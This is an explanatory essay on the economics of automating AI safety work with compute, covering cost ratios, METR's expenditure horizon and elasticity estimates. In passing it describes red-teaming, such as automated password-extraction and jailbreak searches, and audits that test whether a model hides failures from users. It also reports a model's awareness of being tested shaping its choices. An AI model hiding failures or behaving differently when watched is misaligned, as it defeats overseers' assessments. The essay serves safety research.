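# When AI Turns Labor-Limited Safety Work into Work That Compute Can Buy

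## What safety work consists of and why people have limited it

AI safety aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Much of the field's practical output is safety assurance, which means both the evidence that a given system will not cause such harm and the work of producing that evidence. For most of the field's history, skilled people did nearly all of this work, so their available hours limited how much got done. AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, now do parts of it. A company or charity can therefore buy some safety work without hiring anyone. What it can buy, at what price, and with how much assurance varies by task.

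Compute is processing time on AI chips. Buyers get it by renting hardware or by paying for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, which AI companies sell by the million. Safety work uses compute in two ways. AI labor is work that models do, and its price is the price of inference, which means running a trained model. Experiment compute goes into training or testing the models under study. If a researcher has an AI agent write a test and then runs it a thousand times on a new model, writing the test is AI labor and running it takes experiment compute.

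### Four kinds of work

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or misbehave. A red-teamer might spend a day looking for phrasings that get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, and finding a handful would be a good result.

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has harmful tendencies or hidden aims. Auditors put the model in staged situations, such as one where it could hide a mistake from its user, and study what it does. They also use other evidence. In one such assessment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined a behavioral audit with reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use and a review of the training data.

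Monitoring means reading the actions or outputs of AI systems in use to catch misbehavior. It is difficult because a popular model produces far more text in an hour than any team could read.

Alignment researchers look for ways to make models do what their developers and users intend, and for ways to tell whether the models do. They usually work by experiment: they change how a model learns, train it and measure the result.

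### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to release it in six weeks. The figures in this imaginary example only give a sense of scale. The company first chooses which risks to examine. Specialists in biology, computer security and alignment write threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm with the model, and by what steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with their release in September, covers risks including chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, misaligned behavior and cyberattacks. Choosing risks requires little besides human labor. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, expected AIs to take on substantial technical work in testing and monitoring before they could help meaningfully with threat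 modeling.

Next the team designs tests. One worry at the imaginary company is that the model, working as a programmer, will hide a failure from the person who set the task. An engineer builds a mock software project with a bug the model cannot fix, writes down what an honest report would look like, and has an AI model produce a thousand variations. That takes two people a week, plus some AI labor. Running the tests uses mostly experiment compute. The new model works through each variation ten times, perhaps with a second AI model playing the user, producing 10,000 full transcripts of what it wrote and did.

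Someone then has to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take one person about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, so an AI judge reads them all and flags 200. Real assessments already do something like this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an AI investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10.

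Sorting real failures from false ones is slower. In some of the 200 transcripts, the mock project was broken. In others, the model honestly misread the task or recognized that it was being tested. An engineer and an alignment researcher debate the doubtful cases and agree on 30 real failures. People do this work, with AI summaries to speed it up.

Researchers then try to fix the failures by preparing new training data and retraining the model. They repeat the tests and check that the model has not become worse at other tasks. This work uses human hours, AI labor and experiment compute, but human hours have limited its speed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, call progress on such repairs "still bottlenecked by human researcher time", even where public benchmarks can measure the failure.

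After the model is repaired, senior staff judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A low failure rate means little if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that how much a striking transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model acts in the audit as it would outside one. Collecting more transcripts does not settle either question. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, internal readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

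Making the judgment also means combining many pieces of evidence into one argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, one of which is that the threat modeling is itself sufficient. AI does a small part of this work too, since the assessment includes a review by Claude. In the September system card, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. At the imaginary company, an executive now spends an afternoon signing off on the release, so that a person is answerable for the decision.

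### The evidence that people were the limit

A task is labor-limited when its output cannot grow much without more hours of skilled human work. The best evidence that the field as a whole was labor-limited is that funders had money to pay people but could not find enough of them to hire.

In the early 2020s, people in the field were already debating how to turn money into AI safety, because donors had funds they could not spend well. The argument was that newcomers need supervision from someone who knows the work, so an organization can absorb only as many as its experienced staff can guide. New organizations need founders whom funders trust, and founders earn that trust through their record at existing organizations. The field therefore grew one cohort at a time, and more money did little to speed it up. Funders spent most quickly on things they could easily verify, such as cheap lodging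 for researchers, which were not always the most useful things to buy.

MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for safety researchers, found much the same situation when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They reported that even where funding existed, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell, so organizations hired almost nobody who needed much supervision. Interviewees also thought that AI tools were making the shortage of experience worse. Senior engineers could recognize and fix badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it and others had to redo the work. These are impressions from a sample that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in training, but the supply of beginners supports them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026,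 between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, while organizations still struggled to find senior researchers and heads of operations.

Grantmakers were scarce as well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there were 30 to 60 worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) wrote that one fewer grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, usually meant that millions of dollars would go unspent for another year. Junior recruits alone could not fill the gap because they needed experienced managers. The careers organization 80,000 Hours warned in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend.

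The writer Scott Alexander doubted this diagnosis, replying to lukeprog that he could name five organizations that could use an extra $10 million well. The answer was that a group can have room for more money and still fall below the return that Coefficient Giving looks for, or still be waiting for someone to investigate it. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* goes further and criticizes funders for spending far too little and too conservatively. So money sits idle because of funders' standards as well as a lack of staff. A shortage of grantmakers is also different from a shortage of auditors and researchers, so the MATS interviews are better evidence about safety work itself.

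Compute seems to have been a lesser constraint, although opinion depended on where people worked. Safety researchers outside the AI companies tended to say, at least until recently, that compute did not hold them back much, while those inside said they gained a great deal from having plenty of it. The outsiders may not have imagined what they could do with more. Large experiments also need infrastructure, contracts with suppliers and close attention to detail, so researchers given more compute might have lacked the people to use it. Both groups were talking about compute for experiments, since compute for AI labor could not run short while agents were unable to do the work.

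The AI safety field is small, but its exact size is uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable headcount for 2026. Counts of staff at organizations devoted to AI safety gave about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, including about 600 in technical work. A commenter on lukeprog's post extrapolated that growth to roughly 1,400 for May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the figure was probably higher, because the earlier count had missed academics and company staff. Even so, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) thought in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

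Funding has grown faster than these headcounts. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimated safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main partner alone. That is around $700,000 for each of the 1,400 people, many of whom are paid by companies or governments and need no grant. More funding may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection of roughly $40 billion a year in additional American philanthropy, for all causes together, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed, as Austin Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

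### When compute can buy a task

A task is compute-purchasable when its accepted output grows with spending on compute while human hours grow little or not at all. That requires three conditions:

1. An AI can do the task well enough.
2. The cost of each accepted result, checking included, is below what a person would cost.
3. Output keeps rising with spending, without a matching rise in human hours.

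Whether the second condition holds often depends on the cost of checking. If one attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of attempts pass, then an accepted result costs (*a* + *c*)/*p* on average. For example, an agent's attempts might cost $2 each, with one in ten passing. If a person paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check each attempt, *c* is $10 and an accepted result costs $120. If a program checks each attempt for a cent, an accepted result costs about $20.

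The third condition is harder to meet, because AI can reduce the human time a task takes and still leave it labor-limited. An agent that halves the human time needed for each result doubles what the current staff can produce, but increasing output another tenfold would still require ten times the staff. Hobbhahn had this problem in mind when he asked which safety method could turn a billion dollars of compute into a predictable increase in safety.

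One simple case meets all three. A company gives its chatbot a password, tells it never to reveal the password, and wants to know which messages make it do so. An AI attacker writes the messages, and a few lines of code search every reply for the password. Language models write such messages competently, and each attempt costs a fraction of what a person's time would. A budget ten times larger buys ten times as many attempts, with the same engineer supervising. New kinds of successful attack will appear more and more slowly, but they will keep appearing for a while.

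Automatic checking makes this easy. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls problems whose results anyone can verify as a number "number-go-up tasks", and includes resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) among them. Repairing failures that benchmarks already measure, which Chen and colleagues assigned to AI agents, is a larger candidate of the same type. People still have to decide which measurements are worth improving.

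An agent that Anthropic built for its 2025 alignment assessment of the Claude 4 models failed the third condition. It searched for worrying behavior without being told what to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that it found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in models, but in doing so it produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review. Running the agent more produces more transcripts, which take more hours to read. A companion agent built tests for a behavior that a researcher had already specified, and it distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. The person's main contribution was to describe the behavior once. AI judges now score audit transcripts, and they could reduce the human work in open-ended search too, provided that people can trust the scores without rereading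 most of the transcripts.

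## When buying compute is cheaper than paying a person

Buying compute for a task makes sense only if an accepted result costs less than a person would charge for it. The simplest comparison is the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI run divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose an engineer paid $120 an hour needs eight hours for a job, which comes to $960. If an agent finishes the job with $30 of tokens, the cost ratio is about 3%.

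Both costs in the ratio depend on choices about how to measure them. The agent's cost may or may not include experiment compute and failed runs. The person's cost depends on how long the task takes people, which is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, hires skilled contractors to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these times probably overstate what an expert would need, because the contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. This makes agents look cheaper than they would if compared with an experienced colleague. METR's averages also leave out people who tried and failed, which creates a bias in the other direction. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took those attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon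 trend*, the length of task that models could handle rose by 28% to 47%.

### Why an hourly rate misleads

Researchers report rates of $22 and $4 an hour for AI agents that run alignment experiments, far less than a skilled person earns. But comparing hourly rates is fair only if an agent's hundredth hour is worth about as much as its first, and often it isn't. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both people and agents have attempted. The agents improved their scores quickly and then stalled, while people started slowly and kept improving. Even if its hourly price stays the same, an agent like that can be a better buy than a person on a $1,000 budget and a worse one on a $10,000 budget.

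In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that takes this into account, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve equal improvement on a problem. As the budget grows, the agent's improvement rises steeply and then flattens, while the person's rises more slowly but keeps rising. The agent is therefore the better buy below the horizon, and the person is the better buy above it. Ideally both budgets include every cost, so the agent's covers the experiments it runs as well as its tokens.

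An agent that achieves nothing has a horizon of zero. If an agent stays ahead at every budget, the curves never cross, so it has no finite horizon.

### Why running the agent twice does not double the gain

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $2,000, two such runs may not beat $4,000 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. Agents pick faster for the same money but reach only the low branches.

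Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If a buyer spends *H* on people and *A* on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is:

λ × e^(−*hH* − *gA*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*hH*)

Here *h* and *g* are the rates at which a dollar of human effort and a dollar of agent effort, respectively, find apples. The first term counts low apples, which both humans and agents can pick. The second term counts high apples and does not include spending on agents.

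Some invented numbers show the effect. Let 30% of the possible improvements be within the agent's reach, and let a dollar spent on the agent find low apples ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. With *g* at 1 and *h* at 0.1 for each $1,000, the shares of all improvements found are:

| Budget | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
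| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The second $2,000 spent on the agent adds less than 4 percentage points, because the first $2,000 already produced most of the easy gains. The curves cross at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon.

A sensible buyer would switch from the agent to people well before that, once the next dollar would buy as many improvements from a person as from the agent. In this example, that happens at about $1,350. By then the agent has found 22% of the improvements, which would have cost about $2,500 with people. The agent has therefore saved roughly $1,200, much less than one might expect from the horizon. In the model, people who take over afterwards still find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the gain is one-time until a stronger AI model can find harder improvements.

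The agent's horizon also depends on who has already worked on the problem. Many easy improvements may remain if only people have worked on it, but an agent finds little if an earlier one of similar ability has already tried. Cunningham and Shetty give only rough estimates of how much agents could add to well-developed algorithms in March 2026, equivalent to about a week of professional labor in one passage and about a month in another. These estimates leave out people working together with agents, and the possibility that a human discovery puts new improvements within an agent's reach.

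In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) makes a related point about research in general. Doubling everything that goes into making goods yields at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy adds almost nothing.

How much diminishing returns matter for safety work depends on the task. A search for new attacks on one model, or for a better training method, gets harder as the easy finds are used up. Monitoring is different because new transcripts arrive every day. An agent that reads twice as many does twice as much monitoring, even if it is no better at spotting the difficult cases.

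### The NanoGPT experiment

METR tested its measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight AI chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest isn't about safety, but it resembles the safety tasks that are easiest to automate, because a program can measure the result.

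To estimate the price of human work, METR asked two leading contestants about six of their records. These took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because the ones for the six known cases were too low. The result was about 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out time spent on background thinking and discussing ideas, which one contestant put at about 500 hours over a year.

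METR then set six AI models to work alone, one run each, starting from the 78th record, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips for its experiments. METR spent up to $10,000 on a single run, over five days, and well over $10,000 in total. The experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the agent's tokens for the rest. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to the chips and ran more experiments than they needed. It does not expect a less wasteful setup to change the horizons much, since the agents' progress had mostly flattened out.

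The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300, and would have looked higher if METR had not rerun the solutions. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were only lucky. In the reruns, the gains made by two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The best run, by Claude Opus 4.8, still showed a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's showed about 1%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have bought a gain of about 4%.

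The contest's maintainer then judged which changes were worth keeping. By that estimate, those changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest's finish line, such as freezing part of the model when it had almost reached the target accuracy. Many of the changes worth keeping were adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought less useful for other models. By contrast, Cunningham and Shetty cite Muon, a training method that people developed for the speedrun in 2024. Muon alone cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

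The dollar figures depend heavily on what human work is assumed to cost. METR recalculated the two best horizons under cheaper and dearer assumptions:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed price of human work tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agents improve early and then plateau than it is for stopping at any particular budget.

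### What newer models change

Stronger models have come out since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

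Buyers can thus already get better models than the ones the NanoGPT horizons describe. On some tasks the crossing point, the budget at which to switch back to people, may now be much higher or may have disappeared. Kinniment and colleagues' results do not establish that. An agent that beats someone who worked on a problem for a limited time has done better at one budget, and could still fall behind at a larger one. It could also do worse on a task like the speedrun, where many people have already made the easy improvements.

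Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) is less encouraging about work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is central to safety assurance, and cheap tokens help little with it if the evaluations that models produce are unusable.

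People can also work with an agent. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would be the better buy if it cost less than $540 more to run than Opus 4.6. This kind of saving makes a researcher more productive, but the work still takes some of the researcher's time.

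### Are agents getting more expensive?

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would pay for about 150 hours of human work at $150 an hour. But this total does not show whether agents are expensive, because it could come from thousands of cheap tasks or a few very costly ones.

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that as agents took on longer tasks, their cost might be rising for each hour of human work they replaced. He used a METR chart that showed how the length of task several models could handle grew with the money they were allowed to spend. The models' lowest costs on the chart ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs could be far higher near the limit of a model's ability.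 GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it failed half the time.

The models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend might partly reflect rising spending, so an agent might be able to do a task long before it made economic sense to use one. Ord called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and some of the OpenAI prices were METR's estimates, which may have been too high.

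A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the typical successful run on a task close to a model's 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a person, and that this ratio had not risen as models improved. Newer models' runs could cost more, but that did not help explain the growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months when the reanalysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

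The two analyses differ mainly in how they calculate hourly cost. Ord divided the budget at which a model reached a given horizon by the length of that horizon. But that budget has to be large enough for the longest and most expensive tasks the model completes, and those successes help raise the horizon. For GPT-5, the median success on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, while reaching a horizon of that length took a budget of more than $10 under Ord's method. The reanalysis estimated that this method overstated typical costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

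The 3% figure has its own selection problem because it covers only successful runs. Among tasks of the same length, agents may succeed mostly at those that are cheap for them. A buyer also pays for failures. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human price. If failures cost five times as much, because agents keep trying until the budget runs out, it rises to 18%. The reanalysis found no upward trend when it included failed runs, although they noticeably raised the figures for some of OpenAI's reasoning models. It therefore provides stronger evidence that the ratio is not rising than that it is 3%. It also counts only token costs, which were a small part of the bill on NanoGPT.

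Ord's warning still matters to a buyer who needs a particular difficult task done and will keep paying until the agent reaches its limit. The reanalysis is the better guide for a buyer with many tasks, who can cap the spending on each, keep the successes and give the failed tasks to people.

Falling prices shorten any period in which an agent can do a task but costs too much. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an agent that cost $350 an hour would fall below Ord's figure of $120 an hour for a person in about five months. The estimate comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of agents working on long projects may fall at a different rate.

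### Counting the cost of checking

Neither side of this dispute includes the cost of checking the agent's work. A program usually does the checking on METR's tasks, but much safety work has to be checked by a person. The relevant figure is then the cost per accepted result, which is the combined cost of making and checking an attempt, divided by the share of attempts accepted.

A person would charge $960 for the eight-hour task. The agent costs $30 per attempt, and half its attempts are good enough. An expert at $120 an hour needs two hours to check each attempt, which adds $240. An accepted result therefore costs ($30 + $240) / 0.5, or $540, which is 56% of the human price, although the tokens for one attempt cost only 3% of it. If a second expert would also spend two hours checking a person's work, the human option would cost $1,200, and the agent's accepted result would cost 45% of that.

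Cheaper tokens would barely help. If the price of an attempt fell 13-fold, to about $2.30, an accepted result would still cost about $485. Halving the checking time instead would bring the cost down to $300. The share of attempts accepted matters just as much. If only a quarter were good enough, each accepted result would cost $1,080, and having a person do the task from the start would be cheaper.

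The cost per accepted result is an average over many attempts, so it does not guarantee that enough retries will complete any given task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take people 1.5 to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed would have cost money without producing an accepted result.

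Checking also uses up the hours that compute was supposed to replace. With two attempts for every accepted result, the expert in the example spends four hours checking instead of eight hours doing the work, so the task is still labor-limited. Where the task allows it, an automatic test that rejects bad attempts before the expert sees them would help. Suppose the test costs $1 per attempt, rejects four out of five bad attempts and lets every good one through. Of 100 attempts, 60 would reach the expert, who would accept 50. Each accepted result would then cost about $350 and take 2.4 hours of the expert's time.

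## The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor

If an expert has to spend four hours checking each accepted result, as in the example above, a 40-hour week yields ten results no matter how many tokens the buyer pays for. In other tasks, a larger compute budget can partly make up for missing people. The elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It helps determine how much more safety work a funder can get by buying compute while the number of skilled people stays the same.

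### The production function

A production function is a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. A common one assumes that σ stays the same however far apart the inputs move, and economists call it CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is compute and *L* is labor, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight *a* is between 0 and 1, and at the start, 1% more compute raises output by about *a*%. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily compute and labor can replace each other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

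When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarce one limits output. When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight, so *a* is 0.5, and labor stays fixed at 1. As compute grows, output rises to these multiples of its starting level:

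| Compute | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.7, no amount of compute can raise output much above five times its starting level. This ceiling is (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ), so it depends on compute's weight, *a*, as well as on σ. If the task had relied mostly on compute from the start, with *a* = 0.9, the ceiling would be about 215 times the starting level.

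The value of σ also affects what a funder should buy next. Suppose compute has grown 100-fold. If σ = 0.7, 1% more human hours adds about 0.88% to output, and 1% more compute adds 0.12%. If σ = 2, the hours add 0.09% and the compute adds 0.91%.

The table's first row shows why σ is hard to measure. Doubling compute raises output by 38% at σ = 0.7 and by 46% at σ = 2, and ordinary data errors could easily hide the difference. Researchers therefore often estimate σ from how buyers respond to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a buyer who minimizes costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per worker. At σ = 0.7 that is 1.6 times as much, so spending on compute relative to wages falls by about a fifth. At σ = 2 it is four times as much, so relative spending on compute doubles.

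### Two kinds of substitution

Debates about σ often conflate two questions because compute can run either AI workers or experiments. One is how well AI workers replace human workers, and the other is how well thinking, whether by people or AIs, replaces experiments.

Suppose an agent proposes a new way to train models to admit their mistakes. If its proposals are as good as a researcher's, AI labor has replaced human labor. But someone still has to train a model that way and see what happens. More thinking might cut the number of training runs from twenty to five by ruling out weak versions in advance. If five is the minimum, adding more agents will not reduce it.

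Safety work bought with compute depends on both how easily AI labor substitutes for human hours and how easily thinking substitutes for experiment compute. One way to represent this is to use the production function twice, with a separate value of σ each time. Human hours and AI labor first combine into thinking, which then combines with experiment compute to produce research output.

### The estimate from manufacturing

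Most of the argument about σ in AI concerns research on making AI more capable. People disagree about whether AIs that improve AI software could keep accelerating progress without more chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. In that scenario, thinking would become plentiful while compute for experiments stayed fixed, so compute would be the scarce input.

Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute could stop such an explosion early. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for capital and labor in US manufacturing. Epoch thought that with a value this low, the acceleration would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

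Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to reconstruct this argument. With equal weights on compute and labor and ρ at −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.7), unlimited cognitive labor could make software progress at most about six times as fast. That maximum may be too high, because *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI. Using two thirds as compute's weight lowers the maximum to less than three times.

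There are good reasons to doubt that an elasticity estimated from factories applies to AI research. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labor markets in developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from later work by Oberfield and Raval and cautions that it describes traditional capital rather than AI. Forethought notes that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by several powers of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

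Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. This might take decades in a factory, but Forethought thinks fast AI workers could reorganize research in days or weeks.

Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much AI progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Researchers can also save compute in ways that have no close equivalent in a factory, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

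Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, the maximum speed of progress is about 32 times today's. In that range, a shortage of compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. But Forethought bases this conclusion largely on its judgment, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, that a maximum below 30 times today's speed is somewhat implausible. Its range for σ is therefore an informed guess, no more directly measured than the estimate from factories.

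### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their σ is the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and thinking. They assume that people did all the thinking, which is reasonable for most of the period.

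Their method relies on companies' responses to prices. If companies minimize costs, then:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of computation. The slope of the line through the data is σ. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

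They also tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since experiments may have to grow with the largest models to stay informative. This version divides research compute by training compute to get the number of full-size runs the research compute would allow, which adds a term for training compute to the equation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

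The same spending pattern supports opposite conclusions in the two versions. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of the companies' research costs. If the input is computation, which became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted their spending toward what was getting cheaper, as they would with substitutes. Full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If those experiments are the input, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that hiring more people could not replace it.

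Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version based on raw compute. But adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if that version were right. They therefore lean toward the version based on frontier experiments, though without much confidence.

Their weakest data are on research compute. They had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends on how headcount moved. They warn that it could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much over time.

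*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate with a very different ratio: 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. If the ratio were off by the same proportion every year, σ would not be affected, but when estimates for a single year differ this much, there is little reason to trust a constant ratio over eleven years.

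Whitfill and Wu's own checks also weaken the case for strong substitution. The raw-compute estimate drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they change how they calculate compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. The estimate for frontier experiments stays near or below zero in every check.

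### Objections to these estimates

Wages may not reflect how much researchers contribute. One critic guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. By the critic's figures, the ratio of chip spending to researcher spending was about nine times the ratio of the benefits from doubling each. If companies do not spend where the return is highest, we cannot infer σ from how they respond to prices.

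The authors replied that the mismatch was smaller, because OpenAI had reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. They accepted the broader point that hiring very quickly has costs beyond salaries and that large buyers of chips may get discounts, both of which could bias the estimate. They also agreed that treating all labor as alike was a limitation, since a company cannot easily hire researchers who think ten times as fast.

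Another objection is that a low σ fits badly with the history of AI. By one estimate, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four orders. If σ were 0.7, labor should have become a severe bottleneck, and the share of company budgets spent on chips should have shrunk as chips became cheaper, but that share did not shrink.

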